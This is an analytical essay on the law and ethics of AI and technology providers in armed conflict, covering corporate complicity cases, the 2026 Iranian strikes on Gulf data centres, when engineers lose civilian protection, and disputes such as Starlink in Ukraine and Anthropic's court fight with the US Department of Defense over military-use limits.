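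In 2021 Swedish prosecutors charged Ian Lundin and Alex Schneiter, two former executives of the oil company Lundin, with complicity in war crimes in southern Sudan between 1999 and 2003. The prosecutors alleged that the company asked Sudan's government to have its army secure an oil area, knowing that the army would have to take the area by force. Both men denied the charges. Their trial opened in Stockholm in September 2023 and became the longest in Swedish history. The alleged help consisted of requests and arrangements that made an offensive more likely, not of weapons.

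In October 2025 a civil jury in New York found the French bank BNP Paribas liable for helping the Sudanese government of Omar al-Bashir commit atrocities. It awarded more than $20 million to three refugees from Sudan, and the bank said it would appeal. The bank had given Sudan access to dollars through its Geneva branch, so the jury applied Swiss law on liability for helping to cause an injury. Banking, like a subscription to a general AI model, is an ordinary service that an abusive government can use. The verdict came from one jury under one country's civil law, but it should worry any AI provider that assumes only weapons makers can be liable.

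*Cisco v. Doe* involves the technology closest to AI, though it does not concern an armed conflict. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, say that the US company Cisco designed and customised a surveillance system that helped Chinese officials to find and torture them. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let much of the case proceed. At Cisco's request, the Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to decide whether the two statutes involved allow aiding-and-abetting claims at all. Without such claims, foreign victims would have to show that the company itself committed the abuse, which hardly any technology supplier does.

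None of these four cases concerned a company that supplied AI for military targeting, so managers at N's provider cannot tell from them what conduct a court would find unlawful.

### Heightened due diligence

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, cover much more than crimes. Under them, a company should find out whether it causes harm, contributes to it or is directly linked to it through a customer, and act on what it finds. In armed conflict it should also respect humanitarian law. If it cannot prevent or reduce the harm by pressuring the customer, it should consider ending the relationship.

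Under heightened due diligence, a company also studies the conflict itself. In a 2022 guide, the UN Development Programme asks companies to identify the parties and what drives the fighting, work out how their business affects both, and plan a responsible exit. The UN working group on business and human rights wrote in 2020 that a business in a conflict area is not a neutral actor, because its operations influence the conflict even if it takes no side.

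For N's provider, this would mean asking how A's army checks the recommendations of product (b) before firing, and negotiating a right to suspend the service. With product (a), the provider could look for patterns that suggest military use. It would have to check product (c) mostly before publication, because it cannot withdraw the product afterwards. If it found that A's army ignored civilian casualties and B's did not, the guidance would support cutting off A alone.

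A provider that wants to withdraw may be contractually required to continue its services. Hickey and colleagues note that some US government contracts require companies to keep performing "mission-essential functions" even during a crisis. A clause that excuses a company from performing in wartime may not protect it if it kept operating in an area where conditions were deteriorating without a contingency plan.

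The Guiding Principles have no court or penalties to enforce them. Under the OECD's separate guidelines for multinational companies, governments maintain contact points that hear complaints and offer mediation but cannot order a company to change its behaviour. The EU's 2024 directive on corporate due diligence makes some checks binding, though lawmakers narrowed it to very large companies in 2026 and delayed it until 2029. It also does little about customers, since it covers only the distribution, transport and storage of products, and excludes the distribution of export-controlled goods once a government has authorised the export. The directive therefore largely would not apply to product (b).

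More guidance is coming, but it will also be voluntary. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a planned framework of responsible behaviour for companies that supply military AI. UNIDIR is developing the framework with the UN human rights office and wants companies and governments to help write it.

Due diligence can also affect criminal liability, because an internal report that warns of attacks on civilians is evidence that managers knew about them. A company that carries on after such a report is easier to prosecute, whereas one that never investigates may find it easier to deny knowledge.

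### When a data centre becomes a military objective

The test for attacking property is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, and it also binds states outside the protocol as custom. It has two parts:

1. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use.
2. Its destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

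An object that fails either part is civilian, and nobody may attack it. A data centre's status normally depends on its current use or its "purpose", meaning its intended future use. Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a contract between the company and an army is not enough, because the building itself must serve the army. A centre that runs military AI or processes intelligence plainly contributes to military action, but one that only stores the personnel records of civilian park rangers does not, even if the rangers work for a defence ministry.

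The second part rules out attacking an object just because something useful might be inside. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who is in doubt must treat the object as civilian. A centre that trained a model before the war but has since returned to civilian work is also no longer a target because of that training.

Lawyers disagree about whether backups affect the military advantage of striking a data centre. According to a Just Security article, a strike still gives a definate, though smaller, advantage if other centres hold copies of the same data. UNIDIR likewise treats backup arrangements as irrelevant to whether an advantage exists. The opposing argument is that an attacker gains nothing by destroying a server if the army's work moves to another without interruption. This seems persuasive for stored files but less so for AI processing, because spare capacity near a battlefield may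 be scarce and a delay of seconds can matter.

When part of a shared data centre serves an army, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. The attacker must still assess whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive, and must take feasible precautions. The United States and Israel do not count the civilian parts of an indivisible target separately in that assessment. The ICRC does, so it would require A's enemies to consider the destruction of servers that hold only a bank's or a hospital's data. On both views, the attacker must count deaths, injuries and damage outside the building, including indirect harm.

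The developer of a general model is much safer than a company that hosts an army's operations. Humanitarian law applies the test to particular objects, so B cannot treat the whole company as a target merely because A's officers subscribe to product (a). B might lawfully attack the servers that process those officers' requests if the officers used the answers to guide attacks, but the developer's sales office and customer-support building would remain civilian.

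If those servers were in N or another neutral state, B would also need a justification under the UN Charter for using force there. UNIDIR warns that the spread of military computing across neutral countries could tempt belligerents to strike far from the fighting.

### The strikes in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their air strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. UNIDIR describes the attacks as the first documented military operation to deliberately target commercial data centres of this kind. A third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone landed nearby, but it is unclear whether the centre was the target. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and that water used to suppress fires caused further damage.

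Amazon divides each cloud region into separate zones so that customers can survive the loss of one. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates and knocked out or degraded more than 109 services, The Free Press Journal reported. People could not use some banking and food-delivery apps. The Nation (Thailand)'s *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* describes a second disruption in Bahrain later that month. Amazon still expected repairs to take months by the time of an uneasy truce between Iran and the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* (2026).

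Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the centres supported the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". According to Hickey and colleagues, Iran argued that the American military used the centres for intelligence analysis and war simulations. But Iranian state television said the purpose of attacking them was "to identify the role of these centres" in such work. As an article in Just Security points out, an attacker has to establish a target's role before attacking it.

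Nobody has published evidence that any army was using the Gulf data centres. American forces buy cloud services from Amazon, but their rules normally require contractors to keep military data in the United States or on American bases. An article in Just Security suggests that military use of the centres would more likely be for AI processing than for storage, because distance slows the system's answers. The article presents this as a general point about military computing, not as a finding about these sites.

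The lawyers who have examined the strikes differ mainly in how much they conclude from that missing evidence:

| Source | Assessment of the strikes |
|---|---|
| Just Security | Unlawful if no army was using the centres or almost certainly would; otherwise the centres were military objectives, subject to proportionality and precautions |
| ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) | A serious case for targeting such centres in principle, but no showing that these strikes were lawful |
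| Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* | Likely war crimes |

Moffet and Travers argue that bombing a data centre may be indiscriminate even if it has military users, because hospitals, water systems and electricity networks may also depend on it and a drone cannot pick out one customer's servers. Their warning about civilian harm is sound, but their finding of likely war crimes goes further than the public evidence. A war crime depends on what the attackers knew and intended, and Iran's intelligence about the buildings is not public. Just Security's conditional answer is more cautious and easier to defend, though the presumption of civilian status still counts against Iran.

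Iran may also have had reasons that would not justify an attack. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests that Iran wanted to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies, using up their air defences and imposing economic costs. Economic harm alone is not a definite military advantage. The United States has itself claimed a right to attack industries that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil, but most states have not accepted that view. Even under it, the target would need a link to the enemy's ability to fight.

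The threat soon spread to other companies. American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March. Iranian news agencies then published a list of facilities belonging to Microsoft, Google and others, which they called "Enemy Technology Infrastructure" (The Intercept, 2026). At the end of March the Revolutionary Guards named 18 American companies as targets and told their employees to evacuate, according to a newsletter post by Armitage (2026). On 1 April an Iranian attack set fire to the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosted Amazon equipment. The Guards also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, which the city's authorities denied.

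A list of companies has no legal effect. Each of their buildings would still have to pass the two-part test on the day of the attack. Several of the 18 companies, such as Tesla and JPMorgan Chase, are not cloud providers. The people who worked in the listed companies' buildings faced a real threat whether or not an attack would have been lawful.

### When an engineer loses protection

A provider's employees are normally civilians, and an enemy may not attack them unless they directly participate in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets out three conditions, all of which an employee's act must meet:

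1. *Threshold of harm*. The act will probably weaken one side's armed forces or disrupt their operations, or else cause death, injury or destruction among people and things that the law shields from attack.
2. *Direct causation*. The act causes that harm in one step, or forms an integral part of a specific, coordinated operation that does.
3. *Belligerent nexus*. The person designed the act to support one party and harm another.

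Causation usually decides whether a technology worker keeps protection from attack. Workers in a munitions factory do not participate directly in hostilities, because many steps separate their work from the shell's explosion, though the factory itself is a military objective. The same reasoning protects a programmer who improves product (b) for A's army in general, for example by making it better at recognising vehicles. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 also excludes general computer maintenance and the open publication of malware from direct participation. On that view, publishing product (c) would not count as direct participation, nor would a technician's work cooling a shared data centre.

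The position changes if an engineer joins a particular attack. Suppose A is planning to strike B's artillery tonight, and an engineer from N adjusts the system to find those guns, checks its recommendations and passes coordinates to the battery. This work meets all three conditions because it is an integral part of one operation, it harms B's forces, and the engineer means it to help A. Many cases between this one and routine programming are uncertain, such as an engineer who sits in A's headquarters and fixes faults as they arise while officers choose the targets.

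Hickey and colleagues warn that an aggressive adversary could argue that anyone who refines a model for identifying military targets is participating directly in hostilities. That argument is too broad under the ICRC's test, which requires a link to a specific operation. But an enemy who accepts it may attack programmers even if the law protects them. UNIDIR expects that armies may soon need suppliers' engineers near the front line, where an enemy would find it harder to tell maintenance from combat support.

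A person loses protection only while taking part, which includes preparation and travel that form part of the operation. On the ICRC's view, an engineer who helps with a strike one night is protected again the next morning. Critics object that this creates a "revolving door" for people who repeatedly take part, and some would allow attacks on them until they stop for good. If an engineer starts an automated overnight search for targets and then goes home, the better view is that participation ends with the engineer's active role, since killing the engineer would not stop the software.

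Civilians who participate directly also lack a soldier's immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. An engineer who never participates can still be killed in a lawful attack on the building, though the attacker must count that death when judging whether the harm is excessive.

### Separating military from civilian systems

The ICRC advises technology companies to assess how armies might use their products, to avoid contributing to violations, and to reduce the risks to civilians. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* states that a company can lose its initial protection through its staff's activities or the use of its property. In 2023, an advisory board to the ICRC urged companies to keep military and civilian digital infrastructure apart as far as feasible. A company can also warn its staff and civilian customers about the danger, so that a hospital, for example, knows when it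 shares a building with an army.

Moffet and Travers think governments already have a duty to separate the two. Humanitarian law requires parties to a conflict to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks, for instance by not placing military objectives in densely populated areas. They compare a shared data centre to a munitions factory in a residential district. The comparison is reasonable, but the duty applies only to the extent that separation is feasible, and UNIDIR treats as open whether it requires strict physical separation. The duty also falls on the warring parties and does not oblige the company to build anything. SMEX, a digital rights group in the Middle East, would place more responsibility on companies. It argues that data centres should not be lawful targets, and that operators and the firms that lease from them must take precautions to prevent the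 centres from becoming lawful targets.

Software partitions may stop one customer from reading another's files, but they do not protect against a fire, and an enemy cannot see them from outside. Hickey and colleagues suggest that companies tell potential adversaries which facilities are civilian and what harm an attack would cause, because an attacker must take such information into account. They add that where a government buys an ordinary commercial product, it may be possible to separate military from civilian work only at the level of the individual user. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable version of the red cross, to mark hospitals and aid organisations, but it would not solve the problem of a server that they share with an army.

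A company's statements about itself can undo some of these efforts. The Record reported that the head of Palantir has said its service is responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine. An enemy could cite such a statement as evidence of what the company's systems and staff are doing, though the statement does not turn any building into a military objective. Hickey and colleagues therefore advise companies to train employees in how to talk about their work.

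Separating military from civilian servers has drawbacks even where it works. Once a building serves only A's army, the hospital that moved out is safer, but B no longer has to weigh harm to civilian servers before attacking the building, and the provider's remaining staff face more danger. If the building is in N, neutrality law also gives N a stronger reason to shut down a closed military facility than a shared public service.

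## Providers that took sides, and governments that pressed them

An AI provider may decide for itself to help one army or cut another off, or a government may make that decision. A provider can refuse to serve one of the armies at all, or it can serve an army but forbid certain uses of its product. Most of the companies in the cases below already had customers on only one side, and their disputes with governments were about which uses to allow.

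Some of the evidence for these cases comes from court findings and named officials, but much of it comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### Starlink and the coast of Crimea

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. Two days later Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly asked Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, for Starlink satellite internet, and the first terminals arrived within days. Tens of thousands more followed. SpaceX donated some, and governments, including those of the United States and Poland, paid for many others. Ukrainian units used the terminals to send drone video, direct artillery and talk to each other.

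The best-known dispute concerns a Ukrainian sea drone attack on the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in September 2022. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) first stated that Musk had told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage near Crimea during the attack. Isaacson soon corrected this. Coverage there had never been on, and Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to enable it. Musk confirmed the refusal and said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". He also cited American sanctions on Crimea, and said he would have complied with an order from the US president.

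According to Isaacson, the drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Ukraine attacked the same port with sea drones about a month later, so the refusal probably delayed such attacks more than it prevented them. Several US senators demanded an inquiry after the book appeared. By then the Pentagon had begun buying Starlink services for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the US government more say over a service that one businessman had largely controlled.

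A second episode is less certain. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage over parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. It cited three people familiar with the order, and a Ukrainian military official told Reuters that an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav had failed as a result. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this intervention was more serious than the one near Crimea, because units lost a connection they were already using in battle.

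In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had also taken steps to curb Ukraine's use of Starlink for controlling drones, because it had never meant the service to be a weapon. Ukraine could keep using it for ordinary military communications.

Russian troops also obtained Starlink terminals through traders, much as fighters in Sudan did. Musk said in February 2024 that, as far as he knew, SpaceX had sold none to Russia, directly or indirectly. In May 2024, a Pentagon official said the United States was working with Ukraine and SpaceX to stop Russian use. In early February 2026, after Ukraine reported Starlink terminals on Russian attack drones, SpaceX made terminals in Ukraine stop working above a certain speed, and then blocked those that Ukraine had not registered. Russian war bloggers complained that units had lost their communications. The Institute for the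 Study of War, a US research group, judged that Ukrainian counterattacks later that month probably took advantage of this.

Article 9(2) of Hague V fits Starlink best, because SpaceX owns wireless equipment and carries other people's messages. On the wider reading of that article, a neutral United States would have had to make SpaceX treat the Ukrainian and Russian armies alike. Instead, American officials paid for Ukraine's service and helped cut off Russia's. They could defend this by citing qualified neutrality, countermeasures or the middle status that Schmid describes, but it would be hard to defend on a strict reading of the 1907 rules.

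### Palantir and Clearview in Ukraine

Palantir, a US data-analysis company, sided with the United States and its allies before the war in Ukraine. In the letter that accompanied its 2020 stock market listing, its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote, "We have chosen sides". He met President Volodymyr Zelensky in Kyiv in June 2022, and Palantir then supplied Ukraine with software that combines satellite images, drone video and other reports to help officers find targets. It also worked with Ukrainian ministries on civilian projects such as mine clearance.

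Ukrainian officials have praised the software, but nobody has published figures that would let outsiders test Karp's claim that it does most of the country's targeting, and as chief executive he has an interest in saying so. The US government did not object to the work. If the State Department licensed it as a defence service, lawyers who treat a government's approval of a service as equivalent to supplying it would count it against the United States, while the narrower reading of the conventions would treat it as private trade.

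Soon after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Clearview AI's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote unasked to the Ukrainian government and offered free use of the company's facial recognition search engine. The US company had built it from billions of photographs collected from the internet, including more than two billion from the Russian social network VKontakte. Ton-That suggested that it could identify the dead, reunite refugees with their families and help guards spot Russian agents at checkpoints. He said Clearview had not offered it to Russia.

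Ukraine's defence ministry began using the service in March 2022, and Fedorov confirmed that officials were using it to find dead Russian soldiers' social media accounts and notify their relatives of the deaths. The Washington Post reported that by mid-April officials had run more than 8,600 searches and contacted 582 families. In November 2023, *Time* reported that more than 1,500 officials had access and had identified over 230,000 Russians. These figures, which come from the company and its Ukrainian users, indicate heavy use but are little evidence of any effect on the fighting. Critics worried that a false match at a checkpoint could get a civilian killed, and that messages to grieving families were a form of psychological warfare.

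Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview 20 million euros in March 2022 for collecting images of people's faces without a legal basis, and Britain's fined it in May. The fines were unrelated to the war, and no neutral government asked whether Clearview's service to one belligerent was a problem.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call, reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Many of them were in data centres in the Netherlands. Sources in the unit told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to choose bombing targets in Gaza.

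Microsoft had said in May that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. After the August report, it hired an outside law firm to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. He cited a general rule against helping "mass surveillance of civilians", which he said Microsoft applied in every country. He added that the investigators had relied on business records and had not read the customer's data.

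Microsoft refused one use of its services but kept the Israeli military as a customer, and Smith said the company would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel. An Israeli official told reporters that the decision would not harm the army's operations. The Guardian's sources said the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first report and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the surveillance may have continued without Microsoft.

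The location of the data also matters for a host state. A newspaper had reported that the data was stored in the Netherlands. If the fighting counted as an international armed conflict, which depends partly on whether one treats Palestine as a state, that report would have given the Dutch government reason to ask whether a belligerent was using Dutch territory for targeting.

### What the Nimbus contract reportedly forbids

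Google and Amazon had much less freedom than Microsoft to withdraw services, because of a contract they signed before the war. The 2021 contract, Project Nimbus, was worth about $1.2 billion and covered cloud services for the Israeli government. Israeli finance ministry officials said at the time that its terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to boycott pressure or refusing to serve particular parts of the government.

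The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported further terms in October 2025, citing leaked finance ministry documents and people familiar with the negotiations. The terms reportedly forbid the companies to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even if Israel breaches their ordinary terms of service, and impose financial penalties if they do. They also reportedly let Israel use any service the companies offer, as long as it does not break Israeli law or infringe copyright. If a foreign court ordered a company to hand over Israeli data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company would reportedly alert Israel secretly by paying it a sum whose digits matched the foreign country's dialling code.

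Both companies denied that they evade their legal obligations, and Israel's finance ministry rejected the suggestion that it makes them break the law. Google has long said that Nimbus is not aimed at classified or military work related to weapons or intelligence. The army's account is harder to reconcile with that claim. In July 2024 Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who led its central computing unit, told a conference that services from commercial cloud companies had given the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to +972, but not which company did what or under which contract.

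No public record shows Google or Amazon trying to suspend a Nimbus service, so nobody has tested the reported terms in court. The pressure to suspend service came mostly from the companies' own staff. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its offices against the contract.

### Chang Guang and the attacks in the Red Sea

Chang Guang Satellite Technology, a Chinese company, sells images from its Jilin-1 satellites, one of the largest commercial observation networks in the world. In April 2025, US State Department spokesperson Tammy Bruce said the company was "directly supporting" attacks on American interests by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. The Financial Times had reported that American officials had raised the matter with Beijing several times and believed the Houthis were using the company's images to target warships and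 commercial vessels in the Red Sea.

Chang Guang called the accusation fabricated and said the company had no business dealings with Iran or the Houthis. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he was not familiar with the situation and that China had worked to reduce tension in the region. The US government had earlier imposed sanctions on the company over images that it said had gone to the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force.

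The American government has not published an image, an invoice or evidence linking a particular photograph to a particular attack. It may have good intelligence reasons for that, but the Houthi case remains an allegation. The allegation also does not establish that Chang Guang chose to supply the Houthis, because commercial images often pass through resellers and the company may not have known who the final buyer was.

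If the accusation is true, it raises a harder legal problem for China than most of the other cases do for the United States. The Houthis are an armed group under a UN embargo, which covers assistance related to military activities and requires China to prevent its nationals from supplying it. Chang Guang also grew out of a state research institute and received money from the Jilin provincial government, so China would find it harder to call the company's sales purely private. The American complaint is still somewhat awkward, since US officials praised Microsoft for giving Ukraine information about Russian cyberattacks. Washington's stronger argument is that the Houthis were firing at merchant ships.

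### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best documented of these cases because it went to court. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 they used a version called Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company's terms already allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

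That autumn the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's internal AI portal. The department wanted a clause that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, which forbade lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conducted the negotiations and announced the company's refusal to drop these two. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

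Neither of Anthropic's two limits depended on which country the United States was fighting. Amodei said the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". An American officer could use Claude to study any enemy's air defences, but Anthropic did not offer that enemy the same service, so the company was not neutral even though it refused two uses.

The limits existed only as written terms. The order records as undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department or a contractor had installed it. A new version had to pass outside testing before it replaced the old one. This made Claude Gov more like a delivered weapon than an ordinary subscription. Anthropic could enforce its terms only by complaining, going to court or declining to supply the next version.

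A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) objected that the two categories had large grey areas and that the military could not negotiate each use with a supplier. Under Secretary Emil Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the department call them in real time to ask for an exception, which an officer in the middle of an operation could not reasonably do. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a group close to the administration, similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may decline the government's business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether the tool will be available.

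These are good reasons to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. They are weaker reasons to punish the company, and the punishment became the main issue in California.

### The threats of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept the clause. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the department or anyone connected to it. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct companies' production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the two limits.

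Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Department of Defense. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the department for up to six months. Trump had threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period.

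Air strikes on Iran began the following day, so for the first months of the war the government had officially banned a supplier while ordering it to continue. Hegseth's formal decision is dated 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, and the same day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

The Wall Street Journal and Axios reported in February 2026 that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir's software, in the 3 January operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Their unnamed sources did not explain what the model had done. Court papers partly support the story. Michael stated that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The court's order does not name the operation or specify what troubled the executive, but it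 records that Amodei told the department, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to that use.

The evidence that the Pentagon used Anthropic's products in Iran is stronger. In early March, *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026) relayed a CBS News report based on unnamed sources. On 17 March, Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) cited Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

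Claude's role there is known only in outline. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a republished BBC story, reports that the department used it to analyse intelligence data through a system called Maven. The BBC's sources described the work as sorting satellite images and drone video and helping to identify possible targets. According to Scientific American, the model summarises information but cannot fire a weapon. No public evidence connects Claude to a particular strike, so its effect on the fighting is unknown.

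Accounts also differ on when this use ended. Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago", according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Several sources told the BBC that the military kept using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran, according to a Taiwanese report by 吳 (2026), *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*. Michael had a reason to present the move as quick and painless, but he is a named official directly responsible for it. Both accounts could be true if some users outside Maven took longer to switch.

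### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The first, from 2010, defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, uses broader wording and sends challenges straight to the federal appeals court in Washington.

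In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March 2026 that suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the 2010 law. In practice, the injunction protected Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and contractors. It did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from lawfully moving to other suppliers.

Lin made the ruling final on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that Hegseth had no power to order contractors to boycott the company. The department had first claimed that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation, but later dropped that claim and argued that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin noted that the government was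 discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2026), by contrast, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case was pending. It weighed a limited financial risk to one company against court supervision of how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the case summary in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer said the main issue was trust and spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

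On 25 September the judges upheld the exclusion by two to one. The majority found that the department had "ample support" for its view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a comment by a technology industry association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, explains the reasoning. The 2018 law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a system to "deny" its use. The majority read these words as requiring no bad intent, so what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant hostile people who act by deception.

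Henderson's reading seems closer to the ordinary idea of a supply chain attack, since the other verbs in the list include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and a company that writes its restriction into a contract is not hiding anything. For now, however, the majority's ruling is the law. It does not force a provider to supply anything, but any American provider that can enforce a limit on military use, not just Anthropic, risks exclusion if the department thinks the limit unreasonable.

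On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. So in late 2026 the military had stopped using Claude and could lawfully exclude it, while the California ruling against the ban on civilian agencies using Claude and the boycott by contractors remained in force.

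### What OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to

Within hours of the ban on Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the department for classified systems. By the end of August, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). None of the companies has published its full contract.

| Company | Terms on military use | Basis |
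|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "all lawful uses"; kept two fixed bans, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans | Court findings |
| OpenAI | Accepted all lawful purposes; no independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control; after an amendment, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | Excerpts the company published |
| Google | Accepted any lawful government purpose; wording against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight, but no veto | Press reports of the contract |
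| xAI | Accepted all lawful uses; no known exceptions | Press reports |

OpenAI's terms look similar to Anthropic's, but OpenAI's published limit on autonomous weapons depends on the department's own policy. If the department rewrites that policy so that a certain weapon no longer needs human control, OpenAI's limit changes too, whereas Anthropic's would have stayed the same. In an internal memo quoted in the California order, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

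OpenAI replied to such criticism that its safeguards did not depend on wording alone. It would run its models in the cloud, keep its own safety filters and involve its own engineers with security clearances. This gives it an advantage over Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its limits on Claude Gov. The size of that advantage depends on whether OpenAI may act on what its engineers see, which the published excerpts do not make clear. OpenAI amended the surveillance clause within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had rushed the deal.

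Some of the companies' staff disagreed with their employers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, according to the court docket in Clearinghouse. Still, none of the four companies asked for a say over which wars the United States could fight with its model.

### What decides whether a provider can stay out

A provider's contract can determine whether it is free to act on a moral objection. Microsoft could cut off the Israeli unit because its standard terms forbade mass surveillance and it had kept the right to enforce them. If the reports about Nimbus are accurate, Google and Amazon gave up that right in 2021, more than two years before the war in Gaza. The "all lawful uses" clause has much the same effect, though without penalties for suspension, because it makes the customer's law the only limit on use. A provider that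 may want to refuse some uses later has to negotiate for that right while the customer still wants the contract.

Governments can also press a company through their other purchases. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked it what the designation meant for them. Much of this pressure came from Hegseth's ban on contractors. Lin later found the ban unlawful, but contractors had begun to look for other suppliers within days, and a smaller company might have gone out of business before the ruling.

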